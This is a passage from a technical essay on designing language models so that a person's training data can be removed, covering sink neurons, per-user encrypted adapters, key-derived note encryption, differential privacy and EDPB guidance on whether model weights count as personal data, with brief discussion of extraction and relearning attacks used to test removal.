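where m is 1 for each weight that the text may change and 0 for every other weight. Text that the provider may later want to remove can change only a reserved block of weights, which the provider deletes after training.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, deleting the reserved neurons made the model forget forests more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training. Once the reserved neurons have learned about forests, the model also uses them on the unlabelled forest stories, so training does less to teach the subject to its other neurons. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. However, the model did worse on the remaining stories.

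Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. For some of the ordinary text they also switch the reserved weights off during training, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. After they deleted that part, the model predicted biology articles worse than a model trained without any articles labelled as biology. It also resisted relearning:

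| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Reserved weights, deleted after training | 350 |

Reaching the same quality on other subjects took about 5% more computation. Shilov and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept because their models were far smaller than commercial ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a related method, GRAM, closely matches the abilities of models trained on filtered data, using one training run instead of one for each combination of abilities.

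Absorption is useful for removing a subject, but less clearly so for removing a person's records. If the user's sister mentioned the same illness in her own chat, the reserved weights might absorb that too, and deleting them would remove information that the retrained reference still has. Deleting the reserved weights also leaves behind some influence of the user's records, because most ordinary text passes through those weights during training, and its updates to the rest of the model depend on what they have learned.

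The method also does not suit a large number of sources. Reserving 64 neurons per layer for each of a million users would require 64 million neurons in every layer.

### Six million sources in one pool of neurons

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this by letting sources use the same neurons in different combinations. In its models, called NULLs, each feedforward network has 500 shared neurons, which are active for every text, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. For each source, a random number generator picks 100 of the sinks. The generator is seeded with the source's identifier, such as an article's title, so the same identifier always gives the same 100 sinks and nobody has to store the list. There are about 10²³² ways to choose 100 sinks from 8,000, and two sources have on average only 1.25 sinks in common.

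During training, each text uses the shared neurons and its source's sinks, and can change the weights of both. No rule assigns facts to either group. If only the user's chats contain her phone number, both groups receive the update that teaches it, but the shared neurons also receive interfering updates from every other text. Each sink is active for only one source in 80, so the sinks learn the number first. Once they predict it, the loss on it is low, and the shared neurons receive only small further updates to learn it. Facts that many sources repeat, such as the symptoms of a common illness, build up in the shared neurons.

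To remove a source, the provider stops using its combination of sinks. This takes no training and no access to the data.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia, with each of about six million articles as its own source. They tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions and measured a truth ratio, the inverse of the ratio used in TOFU: the probability of the correct answer divided by the average probability of several wrong ones. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. They then compared the model with one retrained without the target articles, on three kinds of facts:

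- unique facts, which appear in one article and which the retrained model gets wrong;
- inferred facts, which appear in one article but which the retrained model gets right anyway;
- shared facts, which appear in several articles.

For the chat user, the three kinds of fact might be her phone number, a diagnosis that the model could guess from her medicines, and general knowledge of the illness. When the team replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article, the model lost the unique facts and kept the other two kinds, much as the retrained model did. Gradient ascent and NPO, by contrast, damaged facts from similar articles about as quickly as those from the target article.

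The retrained model fails on unique facts by definition, so the informative result is that NULLs failed on them too. These results are averages over a few hundred facts, so individual articles may still leave a clear trace.

The second experiment removed a large, connected body of text. The team trained another model of the same size on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter novels. They grouped the web text by topic into 5,000 sources and treated the novels as one additional source. With the novels' sinks off, the model's loss on the books and its truth ratio on 200 questions about them matched those of a model trained only on the web text. When given the first words of the series, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Dudley with the sinks on and about a city council with them off.

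Ghosal and colleagues also tested the removal with two attacks. They searched by computer for prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books, and such prompts were about as hard to find as for the retrained model. They then fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on the rest. The model relearned the rest about as fast as the retrained model did, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning reversed removal by NPO.

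On general tests, NULLs did as well as an ordinary model of the same size:

| Test (% correct) | NULLs | Ordinary model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 42.8 | 43.4 | 25 |
| Working out what a word refers to (Winogrande) | 53.0 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 64.3 | 64.5 | 50 |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 63.9 | 63.1 | 25 |

These scores are weak evidence about stronger models. Both models barely beat guessing on Winogrande, so that test could hardly show a loss of quality. Ghosal and colleagues list the small scale as a limitation.

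### Unused sinks and deleted sinks

In these experiments the sinks stayed in the model, and the software only stopped selecting them. Anyone with the weights, the generator and the identifier can select them again without retraining. This raises the question of whether the identifier could serve as an erasure key.

Ghosal and colleagues mention a permanent alternative, which is to set the weights of the source's sinks to zero. Because other sources use the same neurons, the damage adds up. Each request disables 100 of the 8,000 sinks in a layer, so after K requests the share of the pool that is lost is

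1 − (1 − 100/8,000)^K

The pool loses half its sinks after 55 requests and 72% after 100. A layer would need about 950,000 sinks to lose only a tenth of them after 1,000 requests. Permanent deletion is therefore practical for a few large sources, such as publishers, but not for the users of a chat service.

In normal use, the model selects sinks for each prompt by comparing the prompt with a stored numerical summary of each source's text and choosing the closest. If the chat provider did this with users' chats, a stranger who described a similar illness could switch on the user's sinks. The provider could instead reserve them for her own conversations. When she asks for deletion, the provider also has to delete the summary it calculated from her chats.

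### Adapters and external memories

A chat provider that starts from an existing base model needs removable parts only for the fine-tuning. *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs* (Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that confines what each text teaches the model to a small set of adapter weights. The provider can remove any combination of documents at once and can include or exclude a document for a single query. The evidence for the method is strong results on the TOFU benchmark, not a proof.

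*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) presents SIFT-Masks, an exact removal method that fine-tunes a separate model for each source and merges up to 2,500 of them. Simple merging loses accuracy. Methods that recover the lost accuracy usually choose which weights to keep by comparing all the sources, so removing one source means redoing the work for the others. SIFT-Masks chooses each source's weights using only that source's data and a random pattern of plus and minus signs. It was 5–80% more accurate than simple merging, and removing a source took up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods.

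The chat provider could divide its million users into 2,500 groups of 400. A deletion request would then require fine-tuning again on the other 399 users in the group, at 1/2,500 of the cost of the full run, or about $2 by the earlier estimate. No one knows whether a merged model would answer as well as one trained on everybody's chats.

Other designs store information specific to each example outside the weights. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning*, built an image classifier with a memory that holds one entry per training image. The classifier looks up the entries most similar to a new image, and forgetting a training image means deleting its entry. The "key" in their term "key deletion" is the label used for this lookup, not an encryption key. The main network still trains on all the images, so a deleted image can still influence it.

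*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) lists three ways a deleted fact may persist in a language model that looks facts up in a database. The weights may still hold it, the model may reach it through another entry, or a similar entry may supply it. The paper tests for these by keeping the model fixed and changing only the database.

Later training can also undo the separation. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, Sweeney (2026) considers a model that first learns private information and then goes through safety training that teaches it to refuse questions about the people concerned. Because the safety training starts from weights that already contain the private information, subtracting the first update afterwards doesn't remove all of that information. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to continue training a NULLs model without mixing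 its sources.

### Influence left in the selector

Even if every source has its own weights, something has to select which of them to use for a given prompt. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, show that this selector can keep the influence of a removed source. They work with diffusion models, which generate images. Their model consists of a frozen base and one adapter for each source, and removal is exact if the remaining parts give the same image as a model rebuilt without the source, for every prompt. They prove that three conditions are enough:

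- the shared settings, including the base model, are the same whichever sources are present;
- each source's part depends only on that source's data;
- the rule that combines the parts uses only the prompt, the state of the generation and the parts that remain.

A selector trained on all the sources breaks the third condition, because a rebuilt model would have a different selector. When the team removed a source but kept the original selector, that selector weighted the remaining adapters differently from a retrained one in every image, even when the removed source was unrelated to the prompt.

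Their solution is to let each part calculate its own relevance score r for the prompt, from its own source's data. A fixed rule then sets the weight of source g:

w_g = r_g / (w₀ + Σ r)

The sum covers all the sources present, and w₀ is a constant that leaves some weight to the base model. If w₀ is 1 and two artists score 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6 and 0.2. Removing the first artist raises the second one's weight to 0.5, the same as in a model that never included the first.

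In tests with nine invented artists and characters, all 72 removals produced bit-for-bit identical images, for each of seven ways of combining the parts. When asked for a named character in a setting that called for a particular artist's style, the best version with separate adapters got both right 64% of the time, compared with 21% for a single adapter trained on everything.

FlexOlmo has the same weakness in an optional step. After combining the modules, the developer can tune all the router entries together on public text. A classifier trained on each owner's private data selects public documents that resemble that data. If an owner later leaves, the remaining entries still reflect the documents selected using that owner's data. Removal is therefore exact only if the developer skips this step, and skipping it lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

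Even when one source is removed exactly, another may contain the same material. When Murata and colleagues added a near-copy of one character as a separate source, the character still appeared in the images after they removed either version.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Sources in the tests | What the sources share | Quality | Is removal exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | 8 kinds of text | Attention and embeddings, trained on everything | Similar to an ordinary model or slightly better | No |
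| FlexOlmo | 7 private data sets | Frozen public model | Better than joint training with equal computation, worse than with double | Yes, without router tuning |
| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 1 subject | Most weights | About 5% more computation | No |
| NULLs | About 6 million articles | 500 neurons per layer, and overlapping sinks | Equal on four tests at small scale | No, but close in tests |
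| Memory adapters | Documents in TOFU | Base model | Strong on TOFU | Shown only by tests |
| SIFT-Masks | Up to 2,500 | Base model | Better than simple merging | Yes |
| Diffusion adapters (Murata and colleagues) | 9, and 19 in one test | Frozen base model | Better than one joint adapter | Yes |

The exact designs achieve exactness by training on the sources separately. FlexOlmo's modules can complement one another when the model runs, but no module learns anything from another owner's data. NULLs allows joint learning across millions of sources, so the shared neurons depend slightly on each of them. Murata and colleagues therefore describe its results as close but not identical to retraining.

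If the chat provider wants to keep the user's phone number out of other people's chats, scale probably matters more than exact deletion, and NULLs is the most promising design. If the provider wants to promise that her data has no influence at all, training a separate adapter for each small group of users is the better choice.

### Deciding in advance what may have to go

All these designs require the developer to define the sources before training. If FlexOlmo's news module is trained on articles from many newspapers and one newspaper withdraws, the developer has to delete the whole module or retrain it. If a NULLs model groups chats by topic, the developer can't switch off a single user's data. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

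The provider should treat each user as one source, just as sharding works best with each user's chats in one shard. Treating each chat as its own source would let the provider remove one of the user's chats or all ten. But if all ten repeat her phone number, the shared neurons may learn it, because it appears in ten sources. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), the forerunner of NULLs, found a related effect. Its sinks isolated a text less well when the software often gave copies of it different identifiers.

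Some text has no single owner. If a user writes about her sister's illness, the sister may ask to have that text deleted, but it is stored in the user's sinks along with everything else the user wrote.

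## Whether destroying a key can erase what a model learned

If a provider trains a separate part of a model on each source of data, it knows which part holds a user's influence. If it also encrypted that part, it could destroy the key and erase her influence from every backup and checkpoint at once, as it can with her stored chats. Researchers already describe several models as having keys, but they use the word for three different things. An index key tells the software which weights to use. A password determines whether the model answers. An encryption key decrypts the weights, and it is the only one of the three whose destruction makes them unreadable.

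### Keys that select weights

In Laguna and colleagues' image classifier, the key is only a label for looking up an image's memory entry. Deleting an entry takes almost no time, while the methods they compared it with took between 23 seconds and 32 minutes. But the main network also trained on the deleted images, and they describe the separation between the memory and the main network as a tendency of the design, not a strict guarantee. A test of whether an image was in the training data did little better than guessing when applied to the main network alone, which is encouraging, but the result covers only images.

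Deleting an index key may remove even less. In NULLs, the models of Ghosal and colleagues, deleting a source's identifier leaves the weights of its sinks unchanged. When the identifier is the title of a Wikipedia article, anyone can supply it again.

The provider could instead give each user a secret 256-bit identifier and destroy it when she asks for deletion. Nobody could then regenerate her list of sinks, and there are too many possible lists to try them all. But the number of possible lists protects her only if a nearly correct guess works no better than a completely wrong one. This is true of ciphers, where decrypting with one wrong bit in the key gives noise, but probably not of neural networks. Someone with the weights and one sentence from her chats could switch on groups of sinks, keep those that made the sentence more probable, and work towards her list step by step. This attack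 is hypothetical, but nothing in the design rules it out.

Setting the weights of her sinks to zero would remove the information, at other people's expense. In the Wikipedia model, each sink serves

6,000,000 × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000 articles

Zeroing one article's sinks removes at least one sink from about 72% of the other articles, or 4.3 million. By the earlier calculation, 100 deletions would leave each remaining article with 28 of its 100 sinks on average. Giving every article its own 100 sinks would avoid this damage but would require 600 million sinks in each layer.

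### Keys that unlock behaviour

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, built a password into small language models. Khan trained an adapter on two copies of each example, one that began with a password and ended with the right answer, and one that had no password and ended with a marker meaning "blocked". Unless a request includes the right password, an added program also scrambles the model's last activations by reordering them, flipping their signs and reflecting them.

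General questions, code and mathematics each had a separate password. The models gave useful answers to 91% to 96% of prompts with the right password and to at most 10% with a wrong one. Without a password, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 31 to 1.25 million, so its predictions were useless. The program slowed the models by about 40%. Each quality test used only 20 examples.

Khan describes the method as "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content". It works only while nobody can bypass the added program, and a person with access to the files can copy the adapter. If the provider destroyed the mathematics password, the adapter would still contain what it had learned from the mathematics examples. Someone who copied it could remove the scrambling program, leaving only the model's trained response of printing the marker as protection. A short run of further training might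 well undo that response, as it undoes much approximate unlearning.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a more recent design that uses the password to choose between two adapters. One is trained on raw private text, and the other on the same text with personal details masked. A small gate reads the start of each request and picks the raw adapter only if it finds a valid password. The gate chose correctly every time in Shaaban and Elmahallawy's tests. If a password leaks, the organisation replaces it and retrains the gate, leaving both adapters unchanged. Replacing the password is a convenient way to end an employee's access, but it deletes nothing. Shaaban and Elmahallawy assume that an attacker can only send requests to the service. Someone with the files could load the raw adapter directly, without a password.

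In *Pre-Forgettable Models*, Hendrix, Carnemolla and colleagues (2025) trained a medical image classifier in which each disease has its own short learned prompt, which they call a "semantic key", that can be deleted later. The classifier was trained to identify a disease when its prompt was present and to spread probability evenly over all the diseases when it was absent. After they removed a prompt, accuracy on that disease fell to about chance. The large pretrained network stays frozen, but all the diseases share the adapters and the final layer, which were also trained on images of the removed disease. Because training also taught these shared weights to produce even probabilities without the prompt, the drop in accuracy doesn't show that they retain nothing about the disease.

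### Encrypting one user's weights

*LoREnc* (2026) describes a method closer to encryption, which moves part of an adapter's weights into separate "restoration keys" to stop people from using the adapter without permission. Its developers accept that a purpose-built detector might still recognise a protected adapter. Deletion doesn't require such a method, because an adapter is a file that the provider can encrypt with an ordinary cipher.

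For the chat service, the scheme would work like this:

1. The provider starts from a base model that has never trained on chats, and freezes it.
2. It generates a separate encryption key for each user.
3. It trains a small adapter on one user's chats alone, and encrypts the adapter and all its checkpoints with her key.
4. When she opens a chat, the software decrypts her adapter into memory, combines it with the base model and discards the readable copy afterwards.
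5. When she asks for deletion, the provider destroys her key.

The closest published design appears in *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026). It combines a frozen base model, four shared adapters trained on subjects such as code and security, and a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes for each user. The folder holds a personal adapter, a set of preferences among the shared adapters, and vectors that adjust the model's style. Training changes only the personal files, so none of a user's information enters the shared weights.

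One design deletes a user by overwriting her folder with zeros, which is unreliable on flash drives and does not reach backups. Its developers recommend encrypting the folders because a thief could load a stolen one into a downloaded copy of the base model. Giving each folder its own key would also solve the deletion problem, because destroying the key would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups.

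Schneider and colleagues checked deletions by comparing the model's answers without the folder against stored answers from the shared model. In tests with invented users on two small models, 82% and 89% of the comparisons passed. They argue that the failures reflect random variation, which is probably right because both sets of answers come from the same weights. Because the weights are the same, the check also can't detect whether the shared adapters learned from a user's data. The stored answers would contain the same influence, and the comparison would still pass. The guarantee therefore depends on the provider keeping the user's data out of the shared weights.

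Fleshman and Van Durme, in *AdapterSwap*, trained one adapter for each of 21 websites. After they removed documents from a website's data and retrained its adapter, Llama 2's perplexity on those documents rose from 1.8 to 11.9. Their system uses a retriever, a small program fitted to sample pages from every website, to choose an adapter. Encrypting the adapters would leave the retriever readable, which has also learned from the data. A chat service with one adapter per user doesn't need a retriever, because the user's login identifies the adapter.

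### Storage and exposure

An adapter of 20 megabytes holds ten million two-byte weights. One for each of a million users takes

1,000,000 × 20 MB = 20 TB

That costs about $460 a month at the storage price used earlier for SISA's checkpoints. Training costs little more than shared fine-tuning because the software reads the same chats once per pass. For a model with 70 billion weights, this comes to roughly half a cent per user.

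The software can't run an encrypted adapter directly, so the user's adapter is readable in the server's memory while she chats. There may also be a second copy merged with other weights, and a crash report could save the adapter to disk. Anyone who copies it while it is readable can keep using it after the provider destroys her key. The copy could be as revealing as the chats, because an adapter with ten million weights trained on 10,000 tokens has 1,000 weights per token, enough to memorise them word for word. If she chats for ten minutes a day, her adapter is readable about 0.7% of the time, whereas a shared model's weights are always readable.

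For most users, an adapter is also far larger than the text it is trained on. Ten thousand tokens are about 45 kilobytes of text, some 400 times smaller than the adapter. The provider could instead keep an encrypted profile, a page of notes that the software adds to the user's prompts. These notes are harder to delete than they look because the model usually writes them. If a user mentions a door code, the model may copy it into a summary of the day and then into her profile, and destroying the key to the original message leaves both readable.

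Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, solve this with a system called Linera, which calculates the key of each note from the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the note:

k_note = hash(k₁, k₂, …, k_m, own key)

Here k₁ to k_m are the keys of the messages and older notes in the model's prompt. The system doesn't store the note's key, k_note, permanently, so once it destroys the key of one message, nobody can recalculate the key of any note that depended on that message. The software doesn't have to find those notes, even in backups.

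They planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, deleted them, and gave an attacker every file and the current keys. They ran the test with a model that summarised whole sessions and with one that took notes on four turns at a time:

| | Whole sessions | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets recovered after ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| Secrets recovered with one key per message | 67 | 69 |
| Secrets recovered with Linera | 0 | 0 |
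| Notes lost when Linera deletes 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% of turns | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting the lost notes | 27.9 | 31.8 |

If a share p of turns is deleted at random, a note written from f turns survives with probability about (1 − p)^f. With p = 1%, 96% of notes written from four turns survive, but only 37% of those written from 100 turns do. Each user needs one set of keys, which grows by about a kilobyte per deletion until the system re-encrypts the remaining notes. Like an encrypted adapter, Linera doesn't protect text that someone copied before the deletion.

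### Why the readable part must have learned nothing

The chat provider would also like to use the user's chats to improve the model for everyone, and still be able to erase their influence by destroying her key. No cipher or model design makes this possible if the resulting model must equal one retrained without her data.

After training, the provider holds a readable part W and an encrypted part C. W is everything that works without the user's key, including the base model, the shared adapters and any program that chooses between them. Let W′ be the readable part the provider would have had if it had never trained on the user's chats. For any observer with realistic computing power, destroying the key is equivalent to retraining without those chats only if no feasible test can distinguish W from W′. If W and W′ have exactly the same distribution, destroying the key is enough.

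To see why W and W′ must match, suppose that they differ. Then there is some set T of possible models that W falls into more often than W′, say with a probability of 30% instead of 10%. An observer looks at the readable part and guesses that the provider trained on her chats if it is in T. Starting from even odds, the observer is right with probability

½ + (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 60%

The test never uses her key, so destroying the key can't change the result. If the test is feasible to run, destroying the key doesn't achieve what retraining would.

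Conversely, if W and W′ have the same distribution, the only remaining trace of her is C. If the cipher is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish C from an encrypted file of zeros of the same length. The provider could have produced such a file, and a readable part with the same distribution as W, without seeing her chats. So the only thing left to learn is that an encrypted file of a certain length exists, and the provider can delete the copies it can reach.

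W is certain to match W′ if the provider never uses her data to calculate it. Ameur and colleagues prove a similar result for an assistant's notes, and their argument carries over to weights. The readable weights start from values θ₀ that don't depend on her chats. Each training step calculates

θ_next = G(θ, batch, random numbers)

If neither the current weights θ nor the batch depends on her chats, the new weights don't either, and the same holds for every later step. A single batch containing one of her messages ends this independence, because all later steps build on the resulting weights. Indirect use can end it too, for example if the provider selects public texts that resemble her chats or chooses the learning rate by testing on her chats. The proof treats other people's data as independent of hers, so a readable part that has learned nothing from her data may still contain her diagnosis,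 learned from her sister's data.

So once her key is destroyed, her chats can't improve the answers anyone else gets. The provider could relax this limit a little by training one adapter on a group of users and encrypting it under a key calculated from all of theirs, as Linera does for notes. Each member would benefit from the others' chats, but any member could destroy the adapter for the whole group. If 1% of users delete their accounts in a year, an adapter shared by ten people has a 90% chance of lasting the year, and one shared by 400 people has a 1.8% chance. After each deletion, the provider would retrain the adapter on the remaining members, at about $2 a time for a group of 400 by the earlier estimate. A million users would make about 10,000 deletion requests a year, so retraining would cost around $20,000 a year. That is affordable, but it requires retraining as well as key destruction,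 and members still get no benefit from the chats of the 999,600 users outside their group.

### A shared part with limited influence

A provider that accepts a small, measured trace of each user can train the shared, readable weights on everyone's data with user-level differential privacy and keep what is specific to each person in an encrypted adapter or profile. Once a user's key is destroyed, the privacy guarantee limits her remaining influence. At ε = 0.5, the earlier limit of about 62% correct guesses holds for any observer who can't break the cipher. The limit also covers other people's adapters, which build on the shared weights, because further computation on a differentially private result can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses her data again.

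A user's encrypted part supplies the rare facts that private training learns worst, so the shared part needs to learn only the patterns that thousands of users have in common.

Schneider and colleagues name this as the next step for their design but have not tested it, and they list three obstacles. Limiting the effect of each example takes extra computation, strong guarantees reduce quality, and repeated updates use up the privacy budget. If the provider updated the shared part monthly at ε = 0.5, simple addition would give ε = 6 after a year, which allows an observer to be right 99.8% of the time. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the provider would still need a much smaller ε per update or fewer updates. Averaging over many users might strengthen the guarantee, but Schneider and colleagues have not checked that the conditions for this hold in their system.

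Differential privacy can also reduce the retraining that follows a deletion request. *SAFE Machine Unlearning With Shard Graphs* (Dukler, 2023) describes image models whose shards of data are linked, so one request can affect several shards. Where a differentially private guarantee is acceptable, the provider does not have to retrain every linked shard after each request.

### Training on encrypted data

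Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is encrypted too. Khan cites several projects that fine-tune adapters this way, and notes that such methods protect confidentiality but don't necessarily restrict who can use the model. A provider that trained a shared model on chats it never read might still have something to erase.

The proof above rules this out because it concerns what is readable after training, regardless of how the provider computed it. If the trained weights are encrypted under the user's own key, destroying the key erases them, but nobody else can get a readable answer from them without her key, so they amount to an encrypted personal adapter. If the provider decrypts the weights to serve everyone, they are readable and reflect her data. If they stay encrypted under a key that all the users hold jointly,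 destroying that key erases the model for everyone.

Homomorphic encryption would help with the exposure problem, because the provider could train and run her adapter without ever holding it unencrypted, and an intruder on the server would find only ciphertext. But it is far slower than ordinary computation, which makes it unattractive for a large language model that has to answer in seconds.

### Whether keyed training is practical

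A chat provider could offer encrypted personal adapters or profiles with existing tools, and the scheme looks sound for personalisation. It adds little overhead, the cryptography is standard, and a deletion takes effect immediately in every backup. There is less evidence about how well it personalises answers. Schneider and colleagues measured this partly by counting keywords in the answers, for four invented users with clearly different interests, and their largest model had 8 billion weights. One person's chats may also be too few to teach an adapter anything that a page of notes wouldn't convey.

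Keyed training can't replace the training that chat services do now, which aims to improve the model for everyone. To get that benefit, a provider has to let the readable part of the model learn from users, and must then rely on differential privacy or retraining for deletion.

The scheme also can't be added to a model that has already been trained on user data, as Schneider and colleagues point out. To adopt it, the chat provider would have to go back to its base model and retire the one it fine-tuned on everyone's chats.

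## Whether the right to erasure reaches model weights

An encrypted adapter trained only on one person's chats is easy to classify in law, since everything in it comes from that person. A shared model that a chat service fine-tunes on a million users is much harder to classify. The right to erasure applies to personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 17 therefore gives a user a claim on the weights only if they hold such information about her, however much her chats shaped them. If they do, and one of the article's grounds applies, the provider has to erase that information. The dispute is then over what counts as erasure, since nobody can edit the weights line by line.

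### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that neither tokens nor the learned numbers that relate them point to a person, unlike the IP addresses and vehicle numbers that the EU Court of Justice has accepted as personal data. It added that a model producing a correct fact about someone may have assembled it from general patterns. The authority knew about extraction attacks but thought they could take disproportionate effort, and EU law disregards means of identification that nobody is reasonably likely to use.

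It followed that storing a model did not count as processing personal data. Requests for access or erasure could cover a service's inputs and outputs, but not the model. A company could also lawfully use a model even if its developer had broken the law in training it.

The argument about tokens would also exempt a text file, which is itself a list of numbers, none of which identifies anybody on its own. The information lies in how the numbers fit together. A model that can return a private person's contact details, as GPT-2 did, has kept enough of that arrangement to matter for the right to erasure.

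Hamburg's point about effort is stronger. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the book passages tested, so for most people in most models there may be nothing to extract. But extraction can be cheap, at least for a famous novel, since the run against Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $2.44.

### The European Board's case-by-case answer

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In 2024 it asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, saying that the core questions about AI and the GDPR needed a consistent answer across the EU.

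The EDPB gave that answer in December 2024, in Opinion 28/2024. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and left national authorities to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data from the model, directly or by statistical methods;
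- that someone could obtain such data through prompts, deliberately or by accident.

The assessment of whether a model is anonymous covers every means of obtaining personal data from it that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A company can support its case by showing how it selected and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model withstood membership inference and extraction attacks. If it cannot document this, it fails its duty to demonstrate compliance. A model built to reproduce a particular person, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of their voice, cannot be anonymous. By the same reasoning, a personal adapter cannot be anonymous as long as anyone can still read it.

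The EDPB also considered unlawfully trained models. An authority can fine the company or order it to delete part of the training data. If partial deletion is not possible, the authority can order deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. If the company then makes the model anonymous, the earlier breach does not affect later use of the model. Hamburg's third conclusion therefore holds only for models that pass the anonymity test.

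A model may fail the opinion's test because it can recite a politician's home address, and the GDPR then applies to the company's use of that model. But the right to erasure covers only data about the person who makes the request, so the chat user would still have to show, or the provider would have to find, that the weights contain data about her.

### Comparing a model with and without one person

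The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026 for public consultation, set out a more technical test. Data counts as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record in it, link it to other data about the same person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone. Data that fails one of these criteria may still prove anonymous after further analysis.

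The inference criterion matters most for models. The EDPB explicitly mentions AI models because someone can prompt a model with what they already know about a person to learn something new. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, depend on the data under test, and not be obtainable from general knowledge or data about the general population.

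Paragraph 71 explains how to show whether an inference depends on a person's data. Ideally, someone traces how the inference arises. If an automated system is too opaque for that, the controller can compare data produced from the original dataset with data produced without the person's records. If the inference works only with the first version, it relies on those records. If the original dataset no longer exists, the controller can instead show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

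A footnote states the comparison in symbols. D is the original data, D′ is the same data without anything relating to one man, John Smith, and A is the process applied to both. If an inference about a property of John Smith works the same way for A(D) and A(D′), it does not come from his data. If A is the training procedure and D′ is the retain set, A(D′) is the retrained reference, and the test is almost the earlier definition of exact unlearning. A model retrained without the user's data therefore passes the test for her. A model trained with user-level differential privacy comes close to passing, because the guarantee limits how much her data can change any result.

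Exact unlearning still requires a match on every property a model could have, while the EDPB considers only inferences that could affect someone. A faint statistical trace in the weights might therefore be legally harmless. But evidence that someone's data was used in training can be enough to affect them if it reveals something about them. The EDPB gives the example of a dataset that shows Alex belongs to a rowing club. Similarly, knowing that someone used a chat service for people with a particular illness reveals far more than knowing that she used a general one.

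The draft also sets no numerical threshold. The likelihood of identification must be "insignificant in reality", which allows some risk, and the test in a second footnote is a change in belief "on which an action could turn". In the earlier example, a model's chance of saying that the user has a certain illness could rise from 10% to 74% at ε = 2, which might justify treating her differently. At ε = 0.5 it could rise only to 16.5%, which would hardly justify it. The threshold lies somewhere between these two values of ε, but regulators have not set it.

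The footnote removes all data relating to John Smith, not just the records he supplied, which is broader than a forget set. If the user's sister wrote about the diagnosis in her own chat, that text also relates to the user, so D′ should exclude it, although it could stay under the technical definitions of forgetting. The glossary may soften this requirement, because it defines a record as the values "known to relate" to the same individual, which suggests that a provider need not search for mentions it cannot recognise.

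Conversely, a correct guess is not enough to meet the test. If the model infers her illness from a list of medicines using only general knowledge, that does not make the weights her personal data.

Carrying out the comparison literally, by leaving out each of a million users in turn, would cost $5.8 billion at $5,800 per fine-tuning run. The 20 shadow models priced earlier at about $116,000 in total, each trained on a random half of the users, would be cheaper. All but about two of the million users would be in the training data of some models and not others. Several models with and without each user's data would be necessary anyway because training runs vary randomly, which the draft does not address.

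Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for every person in it, so a good average across users is not enough. Hayes and colleagues showed that a good average can easily hide a person for whom the protection fails. An attack that works against even one person counts as a success, but only if the attacker knows whom it worked against. If someone can infer one employee's salary from a large dataset but cannot tell which of the inferred salaries is right, the dataset still meets the criterion.

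The comparison requires the original data, so a provider that deletes its training snapshot promptly must either run the tests before deleting or rely on the argument from general knowledge. A passing result is also not permanent. The EDPB notes that re-identification tends to become easier over time, and that anonymous data becomes personal again once the likelihood of re-identification is no longer insignificant. The same weights could pass in 2027 and fail in 2029 because someone had published a better extraction attack.

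### Scraped data that a model cannot easily give up

On the same day, the EDPB adopted a draft of *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October. The draft covers private companies that collect data from outside sources, so it would apply to the chat provider's base model but not to its users' chats, which remain subject to the GDPR.

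Companies that scrape data usually rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that requires them to weigh their aims against people's rights. The EDPB lists measures that can count in a company's favour, such as excluding certain sources, deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible, and limiting what the model memorises and regurgitates. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that measures after deployment include stronger output filters and restrictions on prompts.

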